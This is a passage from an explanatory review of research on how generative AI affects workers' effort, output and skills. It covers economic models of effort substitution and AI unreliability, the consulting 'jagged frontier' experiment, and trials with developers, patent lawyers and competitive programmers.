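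Contractor and Reyes's result doesn't show that ChatGPT teaches as well as a human tutor, although they note that their gain of 0.28 standard deviations is close to the average of 0.29 for human tutoring programmes. They tested students on one topic just after half an hour of study, whereas tutoring programmes usually last for weeks or months and aim to improve a whole subject. It is easier to raise scores on a few questions about carbon capture than on a general mathematics exam.

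The relevant comparison depends on what a school would otherwise do. For a school that can't afford tutors, it is the 10-point advantage over written hints, even if human tutors would do just as well. If a school already employs good tutors, the uncertain 5.5-point difference is more relevant, along with the cost of having someone check the AI's messages.

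## A model of how effort, skill and AI help combine

Many people in these studies, such as the Turkish pupils who asked the plain chatbot for answers, responded to AI by doing less themselves. A tool's effect therefore depends on how much it contributes and how much less its user does. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models this trade-off mathematically to explain why AI improves results in some studies and worsens them in others.

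### How much effort people choose

The model describes one person doing one task. She has a skill level s, and AI gives her an amount of help a, which is its proficiency, or how much of the task it does when it works. She chooses only her effort e, the time and thought she puts in. Together these make up the total input:

x = e + h(s,a)

In this model, h is what a person's skill, s, and the AI's help, a, contribute before she makes any effort. In the simplest version, h(s,a) = s + a, so one unit of AI help can replace one unit of skill or effort. Aouad and colleagues have in mind tasks that AI can partly do, such as writing, translation, coding and customer service.

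The input produces an output p(x) with diminishing returns. The first hour spent on a report may produce a readable draft, while the fifth may only improve the footnotes. For each unit of effort e, she gives up γ, which could be the value of whatever else she might do with the time. She chooses the effort that maximizes her net benefit, p(x) − γe.

She keeps working as long as another unit of effort adds more output than γ, her cost of effort per unit. Because of diminishing returns, this stops being true at a critical level of input, x*. If the output curve is smooth, its slope at x* equals γ. The critical level depends on the task and on γ, but not on her skill or the AI.

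If skill and AI together provide less than x*, she makes up the difference, so her effort is x* − h and her output is p(x*). If they provide x* or more, the added output would not be worth any effort, so she makes none and her output is p(h).

More AI help therefore at first replaces her effort and leaves output unchanged. Output rises only once her effort reaches zero. In this basic version, better AI never lowers output, because output is the larger of p(x*) and p(h), and h grows as the AI improves.

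### A worked example

Suppose that p(x) = 2√x, γ = 0.5, s = 1 and h = s + a. The slope of the output curve is 1/√x, which equals γ when x is 4, so x* = 4. Raising the input from 3 to 4 is worth it because it adds 0.54 units of output, which is more than γ. Raising it from 4 to 5 is not worth it because that would add only 0.47.

| AI help (a) | Skill plus AI help (h) | Effort (e) | Total input (x) | Output | Net benefit |
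|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

The first two units of help save her two units of effort and leave the output unchanged. She is still better off, because the saved effort is worth 1 to her.

An equally skilled colleague who minds effort less, with γ = 0.4, gets the same AI. Her critical level is 6.25, so without AI she puts in 5.25 units of effort and produces 5 units of output. With a = 5 she puts in only 0.25 units and still produces 5. The AI saved her more effort than it saved the first woman, but it raised the first woman's output by 22% and left hers unchanged. The gap in output between them shrank from 1 to 0.1. Although the two women are equally skilled, a researcher who saw only their output might conclude that AI had narrowed a gap caused by skill.

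### Output per task and output per hour

Aouad and colleagues use "productivity" to mean p(x), the output of a single task, while most field studies use it to mean output per hour. Suppose one unit of effort in the example is an hour, and there is always another task to do. Without AI, the first woman spends three hours on each task and finishes two in a six-hour day. With a = 2, she spends one hour on each and finishes six. A field study would record that her output per hour had tripled, but her productivity in the model would be unchanged because the output of each task is the same.

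Customer support agents gained largely by getting through more cases without solving them much better, so most of the gain would disappear if it were measured per task. For the same reason, when a version of the model implies that AI lowers productivity, workers could still be getting more done in a day. Output per task is a more natural measure for an exam, where finishing early earns no extra marks.

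At a = 3 the example no longer describes working time realistically, because the task would take no time. Real users have to write a request and read the answer, and the model has no separate term for this. Effort and time can also differ in other ways. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), a large behavioural study, found that work with AI can feel faster than it is because it takes less effort. A programmer could spend longer on a task with AI and still find it less tiring.

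### How well the basic model fits the studies

The basic model can explain why some studies find no gain in output even though people used AI. Aouad and colleagues point to a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which AI did not significantly raise the productivity of software developers learning a new code library. The model predicts this result if the developers put in less thought as the AI did more.

The model fits Noy and Zhang's experiment less well. People offered ChatGPT still spent about 16 minutes on their texts, but the texts were better. In the basic model, output can't rise while people are still making an effort, because it assumes that every unit of effort is equally burdensome. But if people get tired, or have to put off more and more important things, the tenth hour is a greater burden than the first.

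To include this in the example, let the total cost of effort be e²/12, so that each further unit costs more than the one before. Without AI, the woman still chooses 3 units of effort and produces 4 units of output. With a = 2, she cuts her effort only to about 2.55, and her output rises to 4.7. Noy and Zhang's participants also worked less and produced more. Aouad and colleagues prove that with rising costs of this kind, more AI help always raises output in the basic model. The flat stretch in the first example therefore results from the constant cost and need not appear in real work.

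Two units of AI help replaced two units of effort in the first example but less than half a unit in the second. The results of models like this depend heavily on how strongly people respond to AI help. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticises a related model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar on this point. In that model, people who rely on AI stop adding to the knowledge that others draw on. Whether that knowledge collapses depends on the size of the response, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure. The response probably also varies a lot between jobs. Doctors, lawyers and engineers can be sued and have licences and reputations to protect, so they may keep up their effort where a student with unsupervised homework would not.

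Two other results do not fit the basic model, whichever cost is used. In the model, effort never rises with AI help, so if effort means time, the model cannot explain why AI slowed down Becker and colleagues' programmers. The model also treats skill as fixed, so a pupil who loses her AI should work as hard and do as well as she did before she had it. That does not fit the Turkish pupils' exam results after using the plain chatbot.

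### Three assumptions that can change the result

Aouad and colleagues therefore add three assumptions to the basic model:

- AI sometimes fails, and people decide how much effort to make before they know whether it has.
- Skill fades over time and grows faster with more effort, so people who leave more to AI now may be less skilled later.
- People differ in verification ability, which is how accurately they can tell good AI output from bad, and more skilled people have more of it.

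Under certain conditions, either of the first two is enough for better AI to lower output per task. All three together can divide people into a skilled group and an unskilled one.

The model also assumes that people think only about the task in front of them. This assumption matters only when today's effort affects tomorrow's skill. Aouad and colleagues checked a version in which people plan ahead, and found that better AI could still lower output, though by slightly less.

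### Is AI help a substitute for skill?

With h = s + a, AI help adds the same amount to everyone's input. In other models, AI can help skilled people more. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) divides AI's contribution into a part that is the same for everyone and a part that grows with the user's skill. For reports written from a template, the first part is larger, and a senior partner gets little more out of the tool than a new associate does. For advice on a client's strategy, the second part is larger, because an experienced consultant knows what to ask. In this model, the worker or a manager chooses how much of the work to give to AI, and effort is not a separate choice.

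In *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model how AI affects different kinds of skill. In their model, AI replaces skill at carrying out a task. It always raises the value of recognising which tasks are worth starting or improving, and may or may not raise the value of knowing what to do in a particular situation.

Aouad and colleagues acknowledge that skill and AI may not be substitutes in every setting. Most of their results on AI that fails and on skill that depends on practice also hold for more general forms of h, including one in which skill and AI help are multiplied. The basic result holds for any h that grows with AI help. But the form of h determines who saves the most effort, so the simple sum is a poor guide to which workers gain most.

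### Teams, wages, prices and AI that works alone

The model covers a single task, so it cannot show what people do with the effort they save. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. The qualities of the tasks multiply, so one bad part spoils the whole. Suppose a consultant has two hours for a report and a presentation, and the quality of each equals the hours she spends on it. If she spends one hour on each, the quality of the whole job is 1 × 1 = 1. If AI writes a report as good as the one she would write in an hour, she can spend both hours on the presentation, which gives 1 × 2 = 2. A study of the report alone would find no improvement, although the quality of the whole job has doubled.

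Companies can also reorganise work around AI. *Chaining tasks, redefining work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that decides which steps of a process to leave to people, which to do with AI's help, and which to hand over to AI. If the steps before and after a given step are automated, the firm may automate that step too, even if a person would do it better. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) models a team in which one worker who shirks can ruin a joint project, and the employer chooses whom to replace with AI. The employer's best choice narrows the pay gap within the team, most of all where the workers' tasks depend least on each other.

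Aouad and colleagues leave wages, employment and demand for later research, though all three could change what a gain on one task is worth. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, model how workers spread across tasks in a whole economy. Total productivity depends especially on tasks with too few workers, while wage inequality depends on how many workers crowd into the same few tasks, so better AI can move the two in the same direction or in opposite ones. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model how layoffs reduce demand. A firm that replaces workers with AI keeps all of the cost saving, but most of the spending those workers cut would have gone to other firms, so each firm has a reason to automate even if all of them end up selling less.

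The model also doesn't deal properly with AI agents that carry out a whole job alone. It can represent leaving a task to AI as effort falling to zero, but it doesn't include the decision to delegate or the work of supervising several agents at once. In *Taking the Easy Way Out*, Fudenberg and Levine (2026) model a junior researcher who either hands a whole project to an AI agent or does it without AI. They assume that resisting an easy, immediate reward is tiring, so having the agent available can leave the researcher worse off even if she never uses it. In the basic model, by contrast, more AI help never makes anyone worse off.

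## Whether the AI is reliable on the task and users can tell

The same AI tool may write a good press release and then misread a spreadsheet, and its user may not know in advance which tasks it will do well. If she relies on it for a task it does badly, her work can end up worse than it would have been without the tool. The basic model leaves out this possibility because it assumes that AI help is always reliable.

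### Consultants and the "jagged frontier"

The best-known evidence is a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, a management consulting firm, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026). Each consultant first did a baseline task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do a similar task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well. The consultants had reason to try hard because, according to the paper, the firm praised the top 20% to their supervisors, and the bottom 5% lost a form of recognition that affects annual bonuses.

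About half of the consultants worked through 18 tasks in developing a new shoe, such as proposing at least ten ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work from simple requests. Compared with consultants without AI, those with GPT-4 alone got grades 30% higher, and those who also had the guidance got grades 34% higher. On average, the AI users completed 12% more tasks and reached the last one 25% sooner.

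The other half used a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders to advise the head of an invented company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed to be enough, but the right answer depended on details in the interviews. The researchers designed the case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong if someone simply pasted in the instructions and the material.

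| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Rating for a clear, convincing argument, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with guidance | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The paper's abstract describes AI users as "19% less likely" to be right, but the main text reports the 19 as percentage points. About 65% of all AI users gave the correct recommendation, compared with 84.5% of those without AI, a relative fall of 23%.

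Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary between what AI can and can't do a "jagged technological frontier". AI may do one task well and fail at another that looks equally hard to a person, even within the same project. Experience of the job doesn't show people where the boundary is.

The guidance did not help them find it. Consultants who received the guidance had the fewest correct answers and spent the least time. Perhaps it made them trust GPT-4 more, although the gap in correct answers between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

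Graders who did not know the right answer gave the ratings in the last column. They found the AI users' arguments more convincing, even among consultants whose recommendations were wrong. A manager who judged the reports by how well they were argued would therefore have preferred the groups that made more mistakes.

The experiment shows that AI can make skilled, motivated people do worse at familiar work. It can't show how often this happens in a consultant's job, because the researchers used only one such task and deliberately chose one that GPT-4 would do badly.

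### Other tasks on which AI made work worse

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) reports an experiment that also found gains on one task and a loss on another. On a task with documents, people with generative AI produced 17% higher-quality work than those without it and improved their completion time by 34%. On a task with data, the quality of their work was 12% lower and they saved no significant amount of time.

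The consultants with GPT-4 finished early, so they may have gone wrong because they did less of the thinking themselves. Haste is less likely to explain the worse results on the data task, where people with AI took about as long as the comparison group. They may have spent the time writing requests and reading answers instead of examining the data, or they may have used AI's flawed answers where their own work would have been better.

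Speed is also a poor guide to whether AI is helping. The consultants who used GPT-4 worked faster on both the shoe tasks and the brand case, but they were less likely to get the brand case right.

Older research suggests that the type of task matters. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 pooled analysis of 106 experiments found losses when people used AI to make decisions and gains when they used it to create content. It compared people using AI with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, so a loss doesn't mean that AI made people worse. The experiments used older AI systems, and the averages may not hold for current ones. Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a similar contrast and point out that it can arise within a single project.

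One likely reason is that a writer can keep a good paragraph from AI and delete a bad one, whereas someone making a decision often has to accept or overrule the AI's recommendation. To choose well, she must know whether she or the AI is right. Accurate information doesn't always solve this problem. Aouad and colleagues describe an experiment by Shi, Singhvi and Singhvi in which a language model's help led to worse decisions in a classification task, even when the statistics it provided were accurate.

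### How quickly people follow advice

Good advice saves little time if people hesitate over every suggestion. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, studied this with a simulated customer-service queue. Participants recommended a joke to each customer during five rounds of five minutes, and their pay depended on their choices. An algorithm gave them advice they could ignore. The experiment varied the quality of the algorithm and how fast customers arrived.

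Aouad and colleagues report that customers got through the system faster only with the superior algorithm. Participants served customers fastest when they used this algorithm and the queue was busy, and in the later rounds this group increasingly accepted its advice by default. *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?*, a University of Michigan news article about research with roughly 400 participants, reports that people were reluctant to use an algorithm's recommendations to make fast decisions.

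The consultants trusted GPT-4 too much on the brand case, whereas many people in the queue were slow to act on advice. *Algorithm Reliance* distinguishes two benefits of trusting good advice. Workers make better decisions if they follow it, but they get faster only if they also stop deliberating over it. Accepting advice by default works well with a superior algorithm but would do damage with a poor one. The experiment's results may not apply to work where mistakes are serious, since a bad joke does a customer very little harm.

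### Why better AI can lower output

Aouad and colleagues show that a user's output can fall even when she knows exactly how often the AI fails and chooses her effort sensibly.

In this version of their model, the AI works with probability q, its reliability. When it works, it gives an amount of help ā, its proficiency, and when it fails, it gives none. The user chooses her effort e before she knows which will happen. Her expected output is

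q × p(e + h(s, ā)) + (1 − q) × p(e + h(s, 0))

and she chooses the effort that makes this as large as possible after subtracting its cost, γe. Output again means the output of a single task, not output per hour.

Suppose p(x) = min(1, x). Output rises one for one with input until it reaches 1, when the task is complete and further input adds nothing. Filling in a form with a fixed number of boxes is one example. Let the cost of effort be γ = 0.3 and the user's skill be s = 0, and let skill and AI help add up. Without AI, each unit of effort adds one unit of output and costs 0.3, so the user does the whole task.

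| Reliability (q) | Proficiency (ā) | Effort | Output if the AI works | Output if it fails | Expected output | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

In the second row, the AI can do half the task and works 80% of the time. The user does only the other half, because extra effort would matter only when the AI failed. Each further unit of effort would add 0.2 units of output on average, less than the 0.3 needed to justify it. Her expected output is 0.9. When the AI can do the whole task, she does nothing, and her expected output falls to 0.8.

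Greater reliability can also lower output. At a reliability of 0.6, the AI fails 40% of the time, so each unit of the user's effort adds at least 0.4 units of output on average. That gain outweighs the burden of the effort, so she does the whole task herself, as she would without AI. At 0.8, she stops working and output falls from 1 to 0.8.

Once reliability passes 0.7, she stops making any effort and her expected output drops to about 0.7. It then rises with reliability, but returns to 1 only if the AI never fails. In this example, a moderately reliable tool therefore lowers her expected output more than a poor one, which she would not trust.

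In every case in the table where her output falls, her net benefit rises, because she values the effort she saves more than the output she loses. An employer who pays for the finished task and does not care how much effort it takes her would see only the lost output.

In the model, access to an unreliable AI can eliminate almost all of a worker's output. Suppose each unit of effort produces one unit of output and costs her 0.95, so the task is barely worth doing. Without AI, she still does all of it. With AI that can do the whole task but works only 10% of the time, each unit of further effort adds only 0.9 units of output on average, because it is redundant when the AI works. That is less than the effort costs her, so she stops, and expected output falls from 1 to 0.1. Employers should probably not expect losses this large, since few real tasks are likely to be so close to worthless to the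 person doing them.

### When returns diminish at an accelerating rate

A loss can occur even if output levels off more gradually. Suppose that output is p(x) = 2x − x² until x reaches 1 and stays at 1 after that, and that effort costs 0.6 per unit. Without AI, the user puts in 0.7 units of effort and produces 0.91 units of output.

Now she gets AI that provides 0.5 units of help when it works, which is 80% of the time, so it provides 0.4 units on average. She cuts her effort by the same amount, to 0.3. Her average input is still 0.7, but it is 0.8 when the AI works and 0.3 when it fails. Her output is 0.96 in the first case and 0.51 in the second, or 0.87 on average. Because returns diminish, she loses so much more output when the AI fails than she gains when it works that her average output falls, even though the AI usually works.

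With other output curves, she has a reason to keep up some effort in case the AI fails. In the earlier worked example, p(x) was 2√x, skill was 1 and effort cost 0.5 per unit. If AI now provides two units of help 80% of the time, it adds 1.6 units on average, but she cuts her effort by only about 1.45 units. Her expected output rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.05.

Aouad and colleagues identify the property of the curve that decides between these cases. Let p′(x) be the slope of the output curve, or how much output a little more input adds, and let p″(x) be the rate at which this slope changes. The quantity

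A(x) = −p″(x) / p′(x)

is the proportional rate at which the value of further input shrinks. If A(x) rises with x, returns diminish at an accelerating rate. For the curve 2x − x², A(x) is 1/(1 − x), which rises. For 2√x, it is 1/(2x), which falls.

The theorem applies when the AI works sometimes but not always, and when the user's skill alone would not make effort pointless. If A(x) rises, greater proficiency at first lowers output. Output may rise again once the user has stopped making any effort, because she has no more effort to cut. If A(x) falls, greater proficiency always raises output.

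The reason lies in how she chooses her effort. Call her total input x₁ when the AI works and x₀ when it fails. As long as she makes some effort, she sets it so that

q × p′(x₁) + (1 − q) × p′(x₀) = γ

The average value of a little more effort equals the burden of making it. When the AI improves, x₁ rises, and she works less, so x₀ falls, but this average must stay the same. Output rises if A(x₁) is smaller than A(x₀), and falls if it is larger.

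When economists describe how people value money, they usually assume that A(x) falls. Aouad and colleagues argue that a rising A(x) is more natural in production, and show that some commonly used production functions have this property under certain conditions. A(x) can rise when each unit of work adds value until a task is finished, but nobody knows in advance how much work the task will need. If every amount of work up to a limit is equally likely to be needed, the output curve has the same shape as 2x − x².

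The paper is theoretical, so it does not show which real jobs have such curves. A report that always benefits from another hour of work may behave differently from a calculation that is finished once it is right. The loss also occurs when each further unit of effort is harder than the one before, but it is smaller because people then cut their effort less.

This fall in output depends on how good and how reliable the AI is, unlike the slow start of many new technologies, when companies are still training people and reorganising. Output would not recover with more time using the same tool unless people learned to recognise its failures.

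### When users can judge the output

The loss disappears if the user can tell whether the AI's work is right before she decides how much to do herself. The AI in the third row of the table can do the whole task and gets it right 80% of the time. She accepts its work when it is right and does the task herself when it is wrong, so output is always 1 and her effort averages only 0.2 units. Aouad and colleagues prove that better AI never lowers output when users can judge its work perfectly.

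Imperfect judgement removes only part of the loss. Suppose she judges the output correctly 80% of the time, whether the AI has succeeded or failed. She does the task herself when the output looks wrong and accepts the output otherwise. She then misses a fifth of the failures, which is 4% of all tasks, so her expected output is 0.96.

If her judgement is right less than about 63% of the time, she does better to ignore it, because most of the output that looked wrong to her would be fine and acting on her doubts would take more effort than it was worth. Her expected output then returns to 0.8. The calculation assumes that judging the output takes no time, but at work, checking an answer can take almost as long as working it out. People also differ in how well they judge AI output, which affects who gains from using it.

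The consultants could read GPT-4's answer before submitting their own, but the wrong answers were well argued, and many consultants didn't notice the errors. Reviewing AI output is therefore no safeguard if the errors are hard to see. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) includes filtering and verifying answers among the skills that determine how much people gain from access to AI.

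Aouad and colleagues suggest that language models might also do some of the judging by attaching warnings to answers that are likely to be wrong, so that people know where to put their effort. In the example, a warning that was right 80% of the time would help the user as much as being able to judge the answers that accurately herself. A warning that was right only 60% of the time would not help, because she would be right to ignore it.

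### What newer models change

The consultants used the April 2023 version of GPT-4. A current model might well connect the interviews with the spreadsheet and recommend the right brand, so the 19-point loss can't be used to estimate the risk today. Dell'Acqua and colleagues expected this, writing that any task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out. Better models may also no longer cause the loss found on the public-sector data task.

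The same paper quotes the AI developer Andrej Karpathy, who argued in 2025 that models improve most in areas where software can check their answers during training. If he is right, their abilities will remain uneven, although the tasks they fail at will change.

The findings about users are less likely to be out of date because they don't depend on the particular case. People with GPT-4 spent less time on a case that needed their attention, and AI made wrong recommendations more persuasive. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but people may then have less reason to look for them and less practice at finding them.

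In the model, better AI can raise output or lower it for a while. In the worked example, raising reliability from 0.6 to 0.8 lowers output by 0.2, and raising it from 0.8 to 1 restores the loss. When people already do little checking on a task, every further gain in reliability raises output. Output is more likely to fall on tasks where AI has only recently become good enough for people to stop checking.

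### Trials that vary reliability

Most trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, so they can't separate the AI's mistakes from the user's response to them. Some newer trials vary only how people use the tool. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) gave 388 employees of a large retailer the same AI and varied the structure around its use. Testing the unreliability model would require giving everyone the same instructions and varying the tool's reliability. The queue experiment came close because it compared better and worse algorithms.

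Researchers could give office workers an AI assistant that fails at random on 5%, 20% or 40% of tasks, and tell them the rate, to match the model's assumption that users know it. They would record how long people work on each task, what they check, how much they change and the quality of the result. A comparison group without AI would show whether the assistant helps at all. A random half of the AI users would also get an accurate warning whenever the assistant failed.

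If the model is right, people will put in less effort as the assistant becomes more reliable, and their work will get worse on the tasks where the assistant fails. On some tasks, this loss will be large enough to lower average quality, and the warnings will remove the loss. If people work just as hard at every level of reliability and still do worse with AI than without it, reduced effort can't be the cause. Researchers would then have to study how people use the AI's answers, such as whether a wrong suggestion leads them away from a solution they would have found themselves.

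## Whether workers keep their skills while using AI

Spotting an AI's mistakes takes knowledge of the task, which people usually gain by doing it themselves. Workers who leave more of the task to AI may therefore get worse at checking its output, and at working without it when it is unavailable or forbidden. In the trials with pupils, copying answers reduced learning, but workers may fare differently because many already know their job and get daily practice at it.

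Failing to gain a skill is different from losing one. A firm that will need experts in ten years should worry about both, but a study of trainees provides little evidence about experienced staff.

### Learning something new with AI

Shen and Tamkin's 2026 trial randomly assigned software developers to work with or without AI help while learning a new Python library, a collection of ready-made code. AI did not make the developers significantly more productive. Aouad and colleagues report that those with AI scored 17% lower on a later test of whether they understood the library's concepts and could read code and find errors in it.

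The way developers used AI seems to have mattered. Those who asked it for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug the code scored far lower. But the developers chose how to use it, so this comparison is only descriptive, as Yao (2026) points out in *When the Scaffold Stays On*. More capable or more curious developers may ask more questions. Summaries of the trial differ on how well the developers who asked for explanations did. Aouad and colleagues write that this use preserved learning, but Caosun and Aral write that these developers still did worse than those without AI, which would mean that careful use only reduces the loss of learning.

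*Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes a trial at Boston Consulting Group that tested whether consultants could do the work of data scientists with AI, and whether they would learn anything from it. Most of the consultants said they had no coding experience. The researchers randomly chose some to get GPT-4 and 20 minutes of training in using it. The others got 20 minutes of training in Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and similar resources. Everyone then had 90 minutes for each of two tasks, drawn at random from three that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 could not complete them alone.

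Data scientists did the same tasks without AI, and their scores served as the benchmark. Consultants with AI scored 49 percentage points higher than the comparison group in coding, 20 points higher in statistics and 17 points higher in prediction. AI users who already had some coding skills did as well as the data scientists in coding and statistics. Afterwards, all the consultants answered technical questions on similar topics without ChatGPT, and Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that the AI users knew more. The AI users were also worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve, which would make it harder for them to know when to check its work.

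Wiles and colleagues compare AI to an exoskeleton, a wearable frame that makes people stronger only while they have it on. But the trial does not show that AI reduced the consultants' knowledge. The comparison group also spent the time practising, with other resources, and three hours of work may be too little to learn much data science. Many consultants also dropped out. Of the 986 enrolled, 487 submitted work, though the abstract gives a sample of 573. If struggling consultants gave up more often in one group than in the other, the comparison would be distorted.

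### Working when AI is unavailable

The customer-support study is more encouraging. As Yao notes, agents who had used the AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than they had before they got it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that workers can learn from AI help. An outage is a useful test because the agents were doing their ordinary work for real customers, so the result doesn't depend on how seriously they took a quiz.

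Some of the added speed may have come from ordinary experience, which makes agents faster with or without AI. Speed is also a narrow measure of skill. An agent who remembers the assistant's wording for lost-password questions will answer them quickly, but she may not know how to handle a fault she has never seen. The outages are therefore good evidence that agents did not become dependent on the assistant for routine work, but weaker evidence that they understood their product better.

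These agents may have learned when many of the developers did not because they had to decide, during a conversation, whether the assistant's suggested reply fitted. They also kept writing most messages themselves, with an example of a good answer beside them. By contrast, a developer who asks AI for a working program can run it without reading it.

Medicine provides an example of experienced people getting worse. Yao cites a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After their clinics introduced AI for some procedures, the doctors' detection rate in procedures without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. If AI was the cause, doctors may have lost the habit of searching carefully. Caosun and Aral describe a year-long study of cancer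 specialists in which early gains from AI gave way to a gradual dulling of judgement, which the researchers called "intuition rust".

### Three months of patent drafting

Few trials have given working professionals AI for months and then tested them without it. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) did this with patent lawyers, who describe inventions and write claims, the sentences that define what a patent protects. A careless word such as "essential" can narrow a claim and make the patent easier to get around.

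The trial included 133 lawyers at 11 American firms that draft patents for Google. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, a randomly chosen two-thirds got an unreleased AI drafting tool from Google, and the rest had to wait until the study ended. After 10 days and again after 90, the lawyers drafted patents from fictional inventors' notes, and those who had the tool could use it. Patent lawyers at another firm graded the drafts without knowing who had used AI. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that the drafts written with AI were 0.34 standard deviations better after 10 days and 0.38 better after 90.

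After 90 days, both groups also reviewed a flawed patent draft without AI, correcting its errors and commenting on its weaknesses. A Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026), reports that among lawyers with at least seven years' experience, those who had used AI scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than those who had not. Less experienced lawyers who had used AI showed no average gain, but their scores were more spread out. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports more strong scores and more weak ones in this group. Yao reports that the researchers took this as a sign that AI helped some junior lawyers learn and replaced learning for others.

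Senior lawyers who used AI for three months then showed better judgement without it, which is evidence against the idea that using AI always erodes skill. But the result comes from only 67 people, and the draft they reviewed was AI-generated. Lawyers who had spent three months correcting AI's writing may have been especially good at finding that kind of mistake. That skill is useful if lawyers will mostly review AI drafts in future. The trial did not test whether they could still write a good patent alone, because everyone who had the tool could use it for the drafting tasks.

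The result for junior lawyers is much less certain. Only 24 of them completed the review, including 7 in the comparison group. With so few, a simple estimate would have a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.9 standard deviations, so AI could have helped or harmed junior lawyers considerably without the trial detecting it. Autor told Lichtenberg that AI is "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". The data support the claim about performance better than the claim about skill. Google paid for the study and supplied the tool, and six of the seven authors work there.

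### Years of programming practice

Yao looked for effects over a much longer period, using records of 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where programmers solve practice problems and compete for ratings. Nobody supervises them, so they can easily use AI. Two prestigious contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) for university teams and the International Olympiad in Informatics for younger programmers, forbid AI and supervise contestants in person. Yao identified the Codeforces users who also took part in these contests.

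The records don't show who used AI, so Yao looked for traces it might leave in someone's practice: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries to fix errors. After ChatGPT's release, users outside the two contests gained about 18 fewer rating points, or roughly 6% of their average gain, for each standard deviation by which they showed this pattern more strongly. Among contestants, the link was weaker and could be due to chance. Among university contest teams whose members had started on Codeforces in the AI era, those whose members had shifted further towards the pattern before the contest tended to score higher, though this result narrowly missed the usual 5% level of significance.

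Yao suggests that many ordinary users may let AI solve problems for them, whereas people who get through AI-free qualifying rounds may use it for hints and explanations and keep practising. If so, those rounds would separate people whose skill has grown from people who only appear skilled while they have AI.

The data are consistent with this, but the pattern in the records is a weak sign of AI use, because programmers who are getting better also solve more problems at the first attempt. That improvement could explain why contestants with a stronger shift did well. The pattern became more common among successive groups of new users, but the change did not clearly coincide with the release of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. The contests also leave out anyone whom AI harmed so much that they failed to qualify, so good results among contestants cannot show that AI helps programmers in general. Because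 nobody supervises the Codeforces contests, some users may also have raised their ratings with AI, which would hide part of any loss of skill.

### How skill grows and fades in the model

None of these studies lasted long enough, or measured skill well enough, to show the effects of years of AI use. Models can show what would have to be true for a loss to occur. In the version of Aouad and colleagues' model where skill can change, people move up through a series of skill levels at a rate λ(e), which rises with their effort e, and slip back at a constant rate μ. They still choose their effort based only on the current task. The AI is always reliable in this version, so any loss comes from changes in skill.

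The earlier example used the output curve p(x) = 2√x and a cost of effort γ = 0.5, so people worked until their total input reached 4. Now suppose there are two skill levels, 1 and 9, and that AI help is added to skill. Unskilled people become skilled at a rate of 0.1 + e, and skilled people become unskilled at a rate of μ = 1. If time is measured in years, a skilled person stays skilled for one year on average.

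In the long run, as many people move up as down, so the share who are skilled settles at

(0.1 + e) / (1.1 + e)

where e is the effort of the unskilled. Skilled people make no effort in this example, because their skill already takes them past an input of 4. Output here means output per task.

| AI help (a) | Effort of the unskilled | Output of the unskilled | Output of the skilled | Share skilled | Average output |
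|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 76% | 5.51 |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 4 | 6.26 | 70% | 5.58 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 6.93 | 9% | 4.27 |
| 10 | 0 | 6.63 | 8.72 | 9% | 6.82 |

A little AI help raises average output slightly, because skilled people produce more with it and unskilled people still practise. With three units of help, unskilled people can reach an input of 4 without any effort, so they stop practising, hardly anyone becomes skilled, and average output falls by more than a fifth. More help eventually makes up for the missing skill, but average output returns to its original level only when help reaches about six units.

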